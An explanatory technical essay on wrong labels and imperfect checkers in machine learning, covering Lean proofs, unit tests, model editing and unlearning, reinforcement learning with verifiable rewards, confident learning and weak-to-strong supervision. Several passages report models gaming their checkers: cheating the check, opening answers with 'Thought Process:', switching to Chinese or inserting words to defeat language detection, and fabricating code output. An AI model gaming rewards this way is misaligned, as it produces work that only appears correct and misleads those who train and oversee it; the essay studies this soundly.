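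Subtraction of natural numbers in Lean stops at zero, so 2 − 3 = 0, and this is a frequent source of errors. If the museum defined age at death as the difference between two natural numbers and asked Lean to prove that the painter's age was under 110, the proof would succeed even with a birth year of 1990, because 1950 − 1990 would equal 0. AI systems sometimes find such gaps before people do. Ammanamanchi and colleagues mention a system called Aristotle that found a trivial proof for a problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, because the formal version was weaker than the problem he had intended.

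Programmers usually check code by running it. A testing program runs the code on chosen inputs and compares the results with the outputs that the test's author expects. Code that calculates age at death by subtracting the year of birth from the year of death passes a test with the inputs 1910 and 1950 and the expected output 40, but it is wrong for anyone who died before their birthday that year. Unlike a proof, which can cover every possible input, tests cover only the inputs that somebody thought to try, and their expected outputs may be wrong.

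### The same birth year in a language model

| | Where the claim is | What exposes a contradiction | How to withdraw an error | What it covers | Who vouches for the premises |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database constraint | In one field of a row | A condition that comes out false | Overwrite the field | Facts that fit the columns | Whoever enters the data |
| Truth maintenance system | In a list of beliefs and reasons | A rule that two beliefs break | Drop a premise and what rests on it alone | Facts and rules that someone has encoded | Whoever enters the premises |
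| Lean | In a formal statement with its proof | A step that doesn't follow | Correct the statement and recheck the proofs | Mathematics that someone has formalised | Whoever writes the axioms and definitions |
| Code tests | In the code and the expected outputs | An output that differs from the expected one | Change the code and rerun the tests | Behaviour on the tested inputs | Whoever writes the tests |
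| Language model | Across many parameters | Nothing built in | Retrain, edit or unlearn, with uncertain reach | Almost anything people write about | Nobody in particular |

Suppose a language model's training text gives the painter's birth year as 1910 six times and as 1901 four times. As with the goldfish myth, the model can give some probability to both answers, because training never tests whether both can be true. It may also answer "1910" when asked for her birth year and "49" when asked for her age at death, if the second answer comes from an obituary that used the wrong year.

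After training on enough biographies, the model can still learn that people are born before they die and give 1990 a very low probability. This tendency resembles the database constraint, but other patterns in the text can override it, so the model may not apply it every time.

Withdrawing the wrong year from a learned model is even harder, because the model doesn't store the year in a field. Model editing finds parameters that strongly affect the answer to a particular question and changes them slightly so that the model outputs "1910". Unlearning trains the model further to make it less likely to produce chosen material, while trying to preserve everything else. Neither method records which conclusions depended on the wrong year, so the age in the obituary may stay wrong.

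Even the direct correction often fails in ordinary use. In *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025), Yang, Sun and colleagues found that edits succeeded 38.5 per cent of the time under realistic conditions, compared with well over 90 per cent in earlier evaluations. Many of those evaluations had fed the model the correct answer word by word while testing whether it could produce the next word. The methods also broke down after a thousand edits in sequence.

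Material that a model has unlearned can also come back. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2025) tested models after rounding their parameters to four bits, a common way to save memory. Models unlearned with methods designed to preserve their other abilities had an average of 21 per cent of the targeted knowledge before rounding and 83 per cent after. Those methods change the parameters so little that rounding can undo the change.

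Leaving the material out of the training data from the start is more reliable. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed text about biological threats before pretraining. The resulting models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning meant to teach them the subject again, although they could still use the information when it appeared in a prompt. For the museum, this would mean finding all the texts with the wrong year and retraining the model without them, which is far too expensive for a single birth date.

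### What a learned model can do without a rule

If the four texts with the wrong year disagreed with each other, giving 1901, 1911, 1916 and 1919, the death-follows-birth rule would accept all of them. A language model would probably still favour 1910, because it can outvote scattered errors in the same way as a classifier trained on random ones. (How to combine conflicting sources more carefully is the subject of a later section.)

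The museum also has questions that nobody knows how to write as a constraint, such as whether an unsigned portrait is in the painter's style, or whether she is being sarcastic about a rival in a letter. A classifier can learn to answer such questions from examples, even if the experts who labeled them can't define what they were looking for. Its answers aren't guaranteed to be correct, but a formal checker can't answer these questions at all.

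Learned models and checkers therefore have complementary weaknesses. Much recent work on language models has the model propose answers and a checker accept or reject them, either to select training data or to reward the model directly.

### Selecting training data with a checker

In the simpler arrangement, a model writes many solutions to each problem, a checker discards those that fail, and developers fine-tune a model on the rest. The share of errors in the remaining data depends on both the checker and how often the first model was right.

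Suppose a checker accepts 95 per cent of correct solutions and 10 per cent of incorrect ones. If 200 of 1,000 solutions are correct, it keeps 190 correct and 80 incorrect solutions, so filtering reduces the share of errors from 80 to about 30 per cent. On harder problems, where only 20 of 1,000 solutions are correct, it keeps 19 correct and 98 incorrect, so about 84 per cent of the filtered data is wrong. Because the same checker accepted all the remaining errors, they are also more likely than a random sample of errors to have something in common that a model can learn.

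Even a small share of bad training examples can affect how a model behaves. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, describe an experiment in which six models learned from another model's worked solutions, 1.2 per cent of which cheated the checker. When the experimenters later rewarded the six models for passing the check, two of them began to cheat within 100 training steps. Keeping only the solutions that had really solved the problem removed the inherited cheating.

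### Rewards from a checker

The more direct arrangement is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model writes a group of answers to one problem, and the checker gives each answer a reward of 1 or 0. In GRPO, a widely used method, the training program subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. It then makes answers with positive results more likely and those with negative results less likely.

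If two of eight answers pass, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each passing answer gets +1.73 and each failing one gets −0.58, so training reinforces a wrong answer that passes as much as a right one. If all eight pass or all eight fail, the model learns nothing from that problem.

The checker can make two kinds of mistake. A false positive accepts a wrong answer, and a false negative rejects a right one. Let a be the share of wrong answers that the checker accepts, and b the share of right answers that it rejects. On average, a right answer then earns 1 − b and a wrong one earns a, and the difference is

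J = 1 − a − b

If the checker's mistakes are random, learning goes in the right direction as long as J is above zero, though more slowly than with a perfect checker. This result resembles the threshold for random label errors and has the same weakness, since real checkers don't make mistakes at random.

Checkers that compare answers by fixed rules err mostly by rejecting correct answers. They may fail to recognise 1/2 and 0.5 as equal, for example. Gupta and Joshi report that in one audit of 226,000 rejected answers, 38.5 per cent were correct. On a standard set of 500 mathematics problems, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4 per cent of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones. Its J, the share of correct answers accepted minus the share of wrong answers accepted, was 0.90. A language model used as the checker rejected 16.2 per cent of correct answers and accepted 33.6 per cent of wrong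 ones, for a J of 0.50.

Model-based checkers are still useful where rules fail. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) found little difference between rule-based and model-based checkers when answers were numbers or simple expressions, but a strong model-based checker mattered a great deal when answers were complicated mathematical objects. However, a model in training can learn to produce wrong answers that the checker accepts. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) found that model-based checkers are more accurate than rule-based ones on fixed sets of answers but easier to exploit during training. Gupta and Joshi describe a case in which 94 per cent of a model's outputs became the words "Thought Process:", because the checker tended to approve answers that opened this way.

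### When the checker makes random mistakes

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model on short programming exercises, using unit tests to check its answers. For a randomly chosen share of problems, they reversed the test results for every answer. Up to a share of 20 per cent, the model's final score stayed within one percentage point of the score with correct results. At 30 per cent it was about two points lower, and at 40 per cent it fell substantially. The uncertainty is larger than the one- and two-point differences. At 20 per cent, the interval runs from 2.9 points worse to 1.8 points better.

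Simple arithmetic explains much of this tolerance. Reversing all the rewards in a group flips the sign of every signal in it, so +1.73 becomes −1.73. If this happens to a share p of the groups, the average signal is 1 − 2p times the correct one, so at 20 per cent it keeps the right direction and 60 per cent of its strength. Reversing 10 per cent of individual results seemed to do more harm than reversing 10 per cent of whole groups, though most conditions had only one or two training runs.

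Plesner and colleagues redrew the errors each time a problem came up, so the model could never learn which wrong answers would pass. When they replaced the tests with a language model that predicted the results, the best score fell from 0.900 to 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter checker and to 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter one. These are single runs, and the two checkers differ in both the number and kinds of mistakes they make.

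### When the model can learn the mistakes

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, planted specific mistakes in an otherwise perfect checker. They trained two models, with 1.7 and 7 billion parameters, on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. Random mistakes mostly delayed learning. Rejecting correct answers written in a particular format also mostly delayed it, because the models learned to avoid that format.

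Even a checker that rejected every answer in English only delayed the models' progress. One model switched to Chinese, and the other inserted repetitive English words that caused errors in the language-detection software.

Accepting wrong answers did lasting damage to the models' accuracy. When the checker accepted answers that were close but wrong, the models learned to give close answers and stopped improving. Gupta and Joshi report that accuracy ended at 64.3 per cent when the checker accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", and at 0.6 per cent when it accepted any answer containing "python", compared with 85.6 per cent with a perfect checker.

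The two words differed in what the models wrote along with them. After "Certainly", the models wrote ordinary working, which was often correct. With "Python", they wrote imitation computer code and made up its output, so rewarding the word taught the model to stop doing the sum. Egashira and colleagues found that the damage depended mainly on how often the rewarded behaviour occurred at the start and whether it usually went with right or wrong answers.

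The checker's initial error rate poorly predicted how much harm it did. A checker that accepted near misses on both sides of the right answer did less harm than one that accepted them on only one side, even though the latter accepted fewer wrong answers. The one-sided error seems to have pushed the models steadily towards answers that were too high or too low. Using a perfect checker on every tenth step was enough to keep a model from getting stuck, but preventing the collapse required using it on every second step.

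These were small models, and the researchers had chosen the mistakes. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, studied mistakes that occur naturally in a set of programming exercises with about three tests each. One group of models earned rewards by passing the original tests, and another by passing roughly a hundred extra tests per exercise. An audit confirmed that 48 per cent of the programs accepted only by the original tests were wrong.

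The weaker tests raised the reward during training by 8.37 points, but the resulting models did only 0.20 points worse on new exercises, with a statistical upper bound of 0.75 points on the gap. This is consistent with the "python" result, even though the weaker tests accept the same wrong program every time, because a wrong program that passes the tests for one exercise doesn't help with the next, whereas the magic word works everywhere. Zhang also found that the models already produced the same wrong programs before training, and that these programs' share of the rewards didn't grow. The experiment covers only 400 training steps and models of up to 1.5 billion parameters, so larger models might still find a general trick.

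### When the answer key is wrong

A checker can also work perfectly but compare the model's answer with a wrong answer key. As with the birth year of 1901, the comparison is correct, but nobody has verified the premise. Earlier researchers had used a dataset of supposedly wrong answers to argue that training tolerates bad answer keys. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) re-examined that dataset and found that 16.4 per cent of the answers were correct.

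After removing those, they trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the remaining wrong answers. It scored 9 points lower on the standard mathematics problems than a model trained with correct answers, and no better than one rewarded only for formatting its answer properly. The wrong answers came from the same model before training, so the answer key rewarded mistakes the model already tended to make.

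Zhu and Kang then studied human errors in a dataset of questions paired with database queries. Of 600 examples they checked, 372 needed correction, and training on the uncorrected examples lowered accuracy by 5 to 12 per cent across five models. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) had proposed adjusting the training signal according to the checker's error rates, which helps when the checker's mistakes fit the method's assumptions. The adjustment didn't make up for the wrong mathematical answers in Zhu and Kang's training data, because those errors depended on the question.

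As with labels, errors that the model could reuse did more harm than scattered ones. The evidence is narrow, though, because 44 of the 46 studies that Gupta and Joshi count as having trained a model used one from the Qwen family.

### The 722 manuscripts

A checker can also examine a model's work after training. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. According to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and warned that some results without Lean proofs could contain mistakes.

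Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42 per cent of the main results had a Lean version. Lean's kernel checks the individual steps of these proofs, so a mathematician can concentrate on whether the formal statement, with its definitions and axioms, matches the manuscript's claim. For the other results, someone has to follow the whole argument, and a fluent manuscript gives little indication of where a mistake might be.

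The day after publication, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error in a proof and revised fourteen others. In a formal proof, a wrong sign normally makes a later step fail, and the kernel rejects the proof. It is unclear from the press reports whether any of the three had a Lean version, and a manuscript can contain an error that its formal version does not. The three withdrawals in 722 can't be used as an error rate, because mathematicians had barely begun to read the collection.

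In an earlier and smaller release, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, the model had formalised the proof of every result in Lean. According to Scientific American, experts soon complained that two of the most exciting results used ideas from the recent literature without properly citing them. OpenAI had presented the problems as having seen no progress for at least a decade. The Lean proofs could not have settled that dispute, because Lean's kernel checks whether a theorem follows, not whether someone else had the idea first.

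## Finding wrong labels and training despite them

Most datasets have no proof checker or answer key. Anyone cleaning such a dataset has to estimate how many labels are wrong, decide which ones to recheck, and choose how to handle the errors they miss.

### Estimating the error rate

Suppose a mail provider has 100,000 messages that users have sorted into spam and good mail. It draws 400 at random and asks trained reviewers to label them again without seeing the recorded labels. If 24 of the 400 recorded labels are wrong, the estimated error rate is 6 per cent. The standard error is √(0.06 × 0.94 / 400), or about 0.012, so a 95 per cent interval runs from about 3.7 to 8.3 per cent, or 3,700 to 8,300 wrong labels in the whole dataset. Halving the width of the interval would require reviewing four times as many messages.

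This formula is an approximation that becomes unreliable when errors are rare (if the sample contains no errors, the interval has zero width). The exact Clopper–Pearson method gives 3.9 to 8.8 per cent for the same sample.

A single error rate can also hide errors concentrated in one group. A class that makes up 1 per cent of the messages contributes about four to the sample, too few to estimate its error rate reliably. The provider would do better to sample extra messages from rare classes and from each language and source, then weight the results by group size to estimate the overall rate.

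People who check labels make mistakes too. When Chong and colleagues repeated an earlier crowd check of labels on film and product reviews, they noticed that some workers spent implausibly little time on each text. They added four conditions to keep such workers out. Agreement between workers, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, rose from 0.13 to 0.46 for the film reviews and from 0.01 to 0.56 for the product reviews.

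### Ranking labels for inspection

If 6 per cent of labels are wrong, a reviewer who reads messages in random order finds about one error in every seventeen messages. Using a trained model to rank the messages can improve on that. The provider splits the data into, say, five parts, trains a model on four of them, computes the loss for each message in the fifth, and repeats this until every message has a loss from a model that wasn't trained on it. If a message is labelled "good" and the model gives it a spam probability of 0.98, its loss is 3.9. Had the label been "spam", the loss would have been 0.02. Reviewers then read the messages with the highest losses first.

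Chong and colleagues measured how much checking this saves on the tweets with restored human errors. They averaged the predictions of three fine-tuned language models and ranked the words by loss. When 5 per cent of the words had the milder errors, checking the top 5 per cent of the ranking found 66 per cent of the errors, and checking the top 10 per cent found 88 per cent.

The ranking helped much less with the crowd's majority errors, which affected about 20 per cent of the labels. Checking the top 20 per cent of the ranking found 48 per cent of these errors, and checking the top 40 per cent found 65 per cent, compared with 20 and 40 per cent for random checking. The models had learned many of these errors, so the wrong labels had losses similar to those of correct ones.

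The loss used to find wrong labels has to be measured on held-out data or early in training, because a model that has memorised a wrong label gives it a low loss. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, trained an image classifier on small photographs labelled by people, with about 40 per cent of the labels wrong. After two passes over the data, a randomly chosen wrong label had a higher loss than a randomly chosen right one 98 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. After forty passes, when the model predicted nearly all of the wrong labels, the figure was 76 per cent.

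One proposed method audits a finished model when nobody has kept the earlier versions. It uses the gradient of each example's loss, which gives the direction and size of the change to every parameter that would lower the loss. Memorising a label shrinks the gradient, but the gradient's distribution over the parameters still depends on both the picture and the label. If a cat is labelled "dog", this distribution doesn't match the average for dogs, and it fits the average for cats better once the label changes to "cat". The audit flags any example that fits better under another label. It ranked a wrong label as more suspect than a right one 96.5 per cent of the time on the same memorised photographs, but only 72 per cent of the time on average on text. These results come from a preliminary paper by the method's inventors.

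### Confident learning

A low probability for the recorded label is weaker evidence of a wrong label if the model is unsure about the whole class. *Confident Learning* (Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang, 2019) therefore gives each class its own threshold. For class j, the threshold is the average held-out probability of j over all examples with the recorded label j. An example counts as a likely j if its probability for j reaches that threshold. If it reaches the thresholds of several classes, it counts only toward the most probable of them, and if it reaches none, it is left out of the count.

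Suppose that of 1,000 messages, 400 are recorded as spam and 600 as good. Those recorded as spam have an average spam probability of 0.70, and those recorded as good have an average probability of 0.90 of being good. A message is then likely spam if its spam probability is at least 0.70, and likely good if its probability of being good is at least 0.90. The counts might be as follows.

| Recorded label | Likely spam | Likely good | Left out |
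|---|---|---|---|
| Spam (400) | 270 | 30 | 100 |
| Good (600) | 20 | 480 | 100 |

The suspected labeling errors are the 30 messages recorded as spam that are likely good and the 20 recorded as good that are likely spam. A message recorded as good with a spam probability of 0.60 isn't included, because 0.60 is low for this model even among messages that users marked as spam. A rule that went by the more probable class would flag it.

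To estimate the total number of errors, the method scales each row up to the full number of messages with that label. The first row gives 400 × 30/300 = 40 errors and the second 600 × 20/500 = 24, so about 6.4 per cent of the labels are wrong. The scaled table also gives the transition matrix. An estimated 360 + 24 = 384 messages are truly spam, and users recorded 24 of these, or 6 per cent, as good. The provider can compare the estimated total of errors with its relabelled sample, and a large gap means that the model or the method's assumptions are wrong.

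The main assumption is that the chance of an error depends only on the true class. Northcutt and colleagues defend it by pointing out that people are more likely to label a leopard "jaguar" than "bathtub". Under this assumption and some conditions on the model's predictions, they prove that the method finds all the wrong labels and no correct ones.

In practice the method flags many wrong labels, along with some correct ones. Northcutt and colleagues changed 20 per cent of the labels in CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. The method flagged 86 to 88 per cent of the changed labels, and 67 to 70 per cent of all the labels it flagged were in fact wrong. Li and colleagues tested it on errors made by people, and found that 92 to 94 per cent of the flagged labels were wrong with ten classes and 84 per cent with a hundred. On food photographs labelled from web searches, only 46 per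 cent of the flagged labels were wrong.

Confident learning's thresholds seem to matter less than the quality of the model. Chong and colleagues found that ranking examples by a pretrained model's loss clearly beat confident learning with the older, weaker text classifiers it originally used. Applying the thresholds to the pretrained model's predictions changed the results very little.

### What audits have found

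Northcutt and colleagues applied confident learning to the training set of ImageNet, which has a reputation for careful labels, and found faults in the list of classes itself. The largest group of flagged pictures was 645 labelled "projectile" that looked like "missile", and the class "maillot" appeared twice in the list. In a hand check of 500 flagged pictures, 58 per cent had a real problem, counting those that show more than one thing.

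Errors also occur in data that developers use to make language models safer, where a wrong label can teach a model that a harmful reply is acceptable. In *Unmasking and Improving Data Credibility*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined 11 datasets of comments and conversations labelled for safety. They found and fixed errors in an average of 6.16 per cent of the labels, and models trained on the corrected data did better. Error rates can be far higher in specialised material. *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026) found errors in about 42 per cent of the items it checked in two datasets of English sentences translated into formal logic.

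Language models can now do part of this work without any training on the dataset. Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, used four models to decide whether a text agrees with its source document. They gave each model four differently worded prompts and averaged the resulting probabilities. Two of the researchers then judged every example where the models' answer differed from the recorded label, without seeing the answer or the label.

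| Dataset | Models disagree with label (%) | Label wrong (%) | Share of disagreements where the label was wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 39.4 | 16.9 | 43 |
| Dialogue | 34.4 | 21.2 | 62 |
| Fact checking | 17.5 | 8.1 | 46 |
| Paraphrases | 22.5 | 6.2 | 28 |

In three of the four datasets, when the models disagreed with a label, the models were wrong more often than the labeller. When the models' confidence exceeded 95 per cent, more than two thirds of the disputed labels were wrong, so confidence is a useful filter. The error rates in the table are minimums, because the researchers assumed that a label was correct whenever the models agreed with it.

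The share of correct flags also depends on how common errors are. *Adjudicator* (2025) tested a single language model on 1,000 items, half of them with wrong labels. The model found 38 per cent of the errors, and 66 per cent of its flags were right, so it flagged about 190 wrong labels and 98 correct ones. At the same rates, a dataset of 10,000 items with 6 per cent errors would produce about 230 correct flags and 1,840 false ones, so only 11 per cent of the flags would be right. In the paper's test, the system found 98 per cent of the errors and flagged no correct labels when it could consult a database of facts about the categories.

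### Removing, relabelling or down-weighting

The simplest treatment is to remove the suspect examples. Li and colleagues removed those their audit had flagged and retrained, in 22 combinations of model and noisy dataset. Accuracy rose in all of them, by an average of 11.6 percentage points. Removing the same number of random examples changed it by less than two points in either direction. In the 11 combinations where they compared methods, accuracy averaged 90.2 per cent after removing the examples their audit flagged, 90.3 after removing those flagged by confident learning, and 85.8 after removing those with the highest loss under the fully trained model. The gains were largest on the noisiest datasets. Removal can change the balance between classes, so Northcutt and colleagues give more weight to the remaining examples of classes that lost many.

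Relabelling keeps the example, but needs a correct replacement. If there are only two classes, the replacement must be the other one, but with more classes the detector may correctly flag a label as wrong and still propose another wrong one. In Li and colleagues' experiments, the proposed label was correct for 39 to 93 per cent of the wrong labels, depending on the dataset, with a median of 73. At the median, automatic relabelling would leave more than a quarter of those labels wrong, and they would then appear to have been checked. It makes sense to relabel scarce or important examples by hand and drop the rest.

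Down-weighting, a compromise between keeping doubtful labels and removing them, multiplies the loss of each suspect example by a number below 1. In the first section's example, users had marked 30 of a hundred order confirmations as spam. If the provider gives those 30 marks a weight of 0.2, they count as 6 against 70, and the loss is lowest at a spam probability of 6/76, or about 0.08, instead of 0.30. The result depends on how good the weights are, and Northcutt and colleagues prefer removal partly because weights taken from an imperfect model carry its errors into the next one.

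### Correcting for the labellers' habits

Some errors remain even after cleaning. If the provider knows how often labellers confuse the classes, it can correct for this mathematically without changing the labels.

Suppose labellers record a true A as A 90 per cent of the time and a true B as A 30 per cent of the time. If the true probability of A for some input is p, the central formula gives the probability that a labeller records A:

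0.9p + 0.3(1 − p) = 0.3 + 0.6p

A model trained in the ordinary way estimates this recorded probability. If its estimate is 0.42, then 0.6p = 0.12 and p is 0.20, so the uncorrected estimate is more than twice the true probability of A.

Developers can apply the same correction during training. The model outputs an estimate of p, the training program multiplies the outputs by the transition matrix, and the loss compares the product with the recorded labels. To match a recorded share of 0.42, the model has to output 0.20. After training, users read the model's output directly, without applying the matrix.

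But the correction is sensitive to errors in the matrix. If labellers actually record B as A 35 per cent of the time instead of 30, p is 0.07/0.55, or 0.13. At 40 per cent, p is 0.04. The closer the two rows of the matrix are, the smaller the denominator and the more it magnifies any error in the estimate. A recorded probability of 0.25 would give a negative p, a sign that the matrix doesn't describe the labels for that input.

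Correcting for wrong labels with a single matrix of error rates often fails when the errors depend on the input. Suppose users mark 90 per cent of all spam and 3 per cent of all good mail as spam, but 30 per cent of one shop's order confirmations. The correction gives those confirmations a spam probability of (0.30 − 0.03)/0.87, or 0.31, although none is spam. Correcting them properly would require a separate matrix for that shop.

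### Robust losses, early stopping and a clean set

Another approach is to make training less sensitive to any single label. Cross-entropy loss grows without limit as p, the probability the model assigns to the recorded label, approaches zero, so a label the model considers nearly impossible has a very large effect on training. The slope of the loss is −1/p, which is −100 when p is 0.01. The simplest robust loss, 1 − p, has a slope of −1 everywhere.

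For the order confirmations with 30 spam marks in 100, the average of this loss is 0.3(1 − p) + 0.7p = 0.3 + 0.4p, where p is the spam probability. It is lowest at p = 0, so the model ignores the minority of wrong marks. With 70 marks, the minimum is at p = 1 and the model is completely wrong. Minimising the loss makes the model certain of the majority label, which reduces the error when that label is right and increases it when the label is wrong. The model also stops estimating probabilities, so a newsletter that 30 per cent of people dislike also gets p = 0.

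Many robust losses mix the two. One of them, symmetric cross-entropy, adds a term with the prediction and label swapped. That term contains the logarithm of zero for every class other than the recorded one. In practice, a fixed number replaces that logarithm, which makes the term a multiple of 1 − p.

Northcutt and colleagues compared several approaches on CIFAR-10 after changing 20 or 40 per cent of the labels. In one version, a label could change to any wrong class, and in the other, they ruled out 60 per cent of the possible changes from one class to another. The table gives each approach's accuracy measured against correct labels, in per cent.

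| Method | 20% wrong, any class | 20% wrong, fewer classes | 40% wrong, any class | 40% wrong, fewer classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 78.4 | 78.2 | 60.2 | 57.3 |
| Reweighted loss | 78.1 | 79.3 | 60.5 | 58.6 |
| Extra layer that learns the labellers' habits | 80.0 | 79.1 | 58.6 | 57.5 |
| Symmetric cross-entropy | 87.2 | 84.4 | 76.3 | 58.3 |
| Removal by confident learning | 91.1 | 91.3 | 86.7 | 86.9 |

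The robust loss helped a lot when the errors were scattered across classes, but with 40 per cent of labels wrong, it lost nearly all of its advantage when the errors were concentrated in fewer classes. Removal did well throughout, except at 70 per cent wrong labels, where no method worked well. But the inventors of the winning method ran the comparison, and they made the errors depend only on the true class, as their method assumes.

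Early stopping ends training before the model memorises the errors. Knowing when to stop is difficult because held-out data with the same errors can't reliably show when true accuracy begins to fall.

With a clean set, in which somebody has verified every label, developers can stop training when accuracy on that set peaks. They can also use it to estimate the transition matrix or to judge which labels deserve trust. The mail provider already has a clean set in its 400 relabelled messages, although 400 is few for all these purposes, and any example that influenced training is unsuitable for the final test.

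### Students that outperform their teachers

Lu and Smith trained classifiers on labels from a larger model, and these mostly did worse than classifiers trained on human labels. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI did the reverse, training a larger model on labels from a smaller one. They used this setup as a stand-in for a future in which people have to supervise systems more capable than themselves.

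They fine-tuned a small language model on correct labels and had it label new examples. A much larger model, the student, then learned from those labels alone. For comparison, they also fine-tuned the large model on correct labels, which gives a ceiling. Their measure is the share of the gap that the student closes:

(student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

If the teacher scores 60 per cent, the ceiling is 90 and the student scores 75, the student has recovered half the gap. A student that copied its teacher perfectly would also score 60 and recover none of it.

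Students almost always beat their teachers, but by very different amounts. On 22 language tasks with yes-or-no answers, a student from the GPT-4 family with a teacher at about the level of GPT-2 typically recovered about half of the gap. On chess puzzles, the share ranged from almost zero with the weakest teachers to over 40 per cent when teacher and student were close in size. The hardest task was predicting which of two chatbot answers people prefer, where students recovered only about 10 per cent.

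Burns and colleagues suggest that the large student model already has most of the knowledge from pretraining, and that the labels mainly indicate which question to answer. They therefore added a term to the loss that rewards the student for confidence in its own predictions, even where these differ from the teacher's labels. This raised the median share recovered on the language tasks from about 25 to nearly 80 per cent with the smallest teacher and the largest student, but made results slightly worse for smaller students.

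Mathematical work on simple models has since shown several ways a student can outperform its teacher. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) analyses small image networks and finds that, with plenty of data, the student corrects the teacher's labels early in training but can lose the gain if training goes on too long. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) describes conditions in which the student's error shrinks as the square of the teacher's, so if the teacher's error falls to a tenth, the student's falls to a hundredth. *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) finds cases where the student keeps improving with more data although its teacher doesn't.

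The student doesn't need to be stronger than its teacher. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) considers a student with the same capacity and training rule as its teacher. With a limited number of labelled examples, the student lacks the information to reproduce the teacher exactly, and what it fails to reproduce can include errors. All of these results concern models far simpler than a language model. The choice of loss also matters in practice. Xu, Yao and colleagues (2025) report in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* that reversed cross-entropy, the extra term in the robust loss above, consistently improved students because it reacts less to a teacher's uncertainty.

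The best recent results come from choosing among the teacher's labels. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) used one set of multiple-choice questions with known answers to train a small network to predict, from the teacher's internal activations, whether the teacher's answer was correct. They then used the network on other question sets and kept only the labels with the highest scores, about 98 per cent of which were correct. The table gives the students' average accuracy, in per cent, over five question sets. The OLMo2 models' teacher scored 43.1 and the Qwen3 models' teacher scored 52.6.

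| Student | Before training | Random selection of teacher's labels | Most trusted labels | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-7B | 65.1 | 69.3 | 73.7 | 73.8 |
| OLMo2-13B | 73.8 | 74.7 | 80.9 | 81.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 72.0 | 78.5 | 80.0 | 80.6 |
| Qwen3-14B | 79.4 | 86.0 | 87.1 | 87.0 |

The trusted labels were nearly as good as correct ones. The students were already far ahead of their teachers before training, so a student beating its teacher shows little here, and the first column is the better comparison. OLMo2-13B gained less than one point from randomly selected labels and about seven from trusted ones. The trust scores became less reliable when applied to a different kind of task, such as going from multiple-choice questions to chess.

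A student can still copy its teacher's systematic errors. Burns and colleagues found that students' rate of agreement with their teachers was often higher than the teachers' accuracy. If a teacher is right 60 per cent of the time and the student agrees with it 75 per cent of the time, both must make the same mistake in at least 15 per cent of cases. On the language tasks, stopping training at the point of highest true accuracy, which requires correct labels, recovered 15 percentage points more of the gap than training to the end. Using the teacher's labels to choose the stopping point recovered only about 5 of those points.

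Larger students copied fewer of the errors, but this may be because a small model's mistakes are odd and hard for another model to predict. A model trained on web text can predict human mistakes more easily, and Burns and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment may be too easy for this reason. If a student learned the goldfish myth in pretraining, it has no better information to correct a human teacher who believes it.

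### Where detection fails

A high loss means that the model gave the label a low probability, which also happens when the label is correct but the example is unusual. Northcutt and colleagues found this in Amazon reviews, using a simple classifier that averages over words. One sarcastic reviewer wrote "Just what the world needs, more generic r&b" and gave one star, but the method proposed five. If the provider removes everything the method flags, the training data loses its sarcastic reviews, and the next model becomes even worse at interpreting sarcasm.

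Hard examples are difficult to tell from mislabelled ones, even with good models. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) scored 103 image classifiers on almost 11,000 difficult pictures. For the five most accurate, 42 to 48 per cent of the apparent mistakes were on pictures that an audit had marked as mislabelled, and the rest were on pictures without that mark. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) also found a mismatch on CIFAR-10 between the label errors that confident learning flags and those that people recognise.

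Errors that depend on the input can reverse the ranking. Suppose users marked 70 of the hundred order confirmations as spam instead of 30, and a held-out model gives every confirmation a spam probability of 0.70. The 70 wrong labels then have a loss of 0.36 each and the 30 correct ones a loss of 1.20, so reviewers who start with the highest losses see the correct labels first. With the thresholds from the worked example, confident learning flags the same 30 correct labels, because 0.70 is just enough to count as likely spam. Removing or relabelling them automatically would raise the share of spam marks from 70 to 100 per cent.

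Errors between similar classes cause a milder version of this. Li and colleagues changed 40 per cent of the labels in each affected class to a similar class, such as from truck to car. Of the labels that confident learning then flagged as errors, 77 per cent were actually wrong with ten classes and 56 per cent with a hundred.

A language model that wasn't trained on the users' marks may correctly identify the order confirmations. But it makes errors of its own, and these matter most where it learned the same misconceptions as the labellers, because an audit that checks only disagreements between the model and the labels, like that of Nahum and colleagues, can't find an error that both share.

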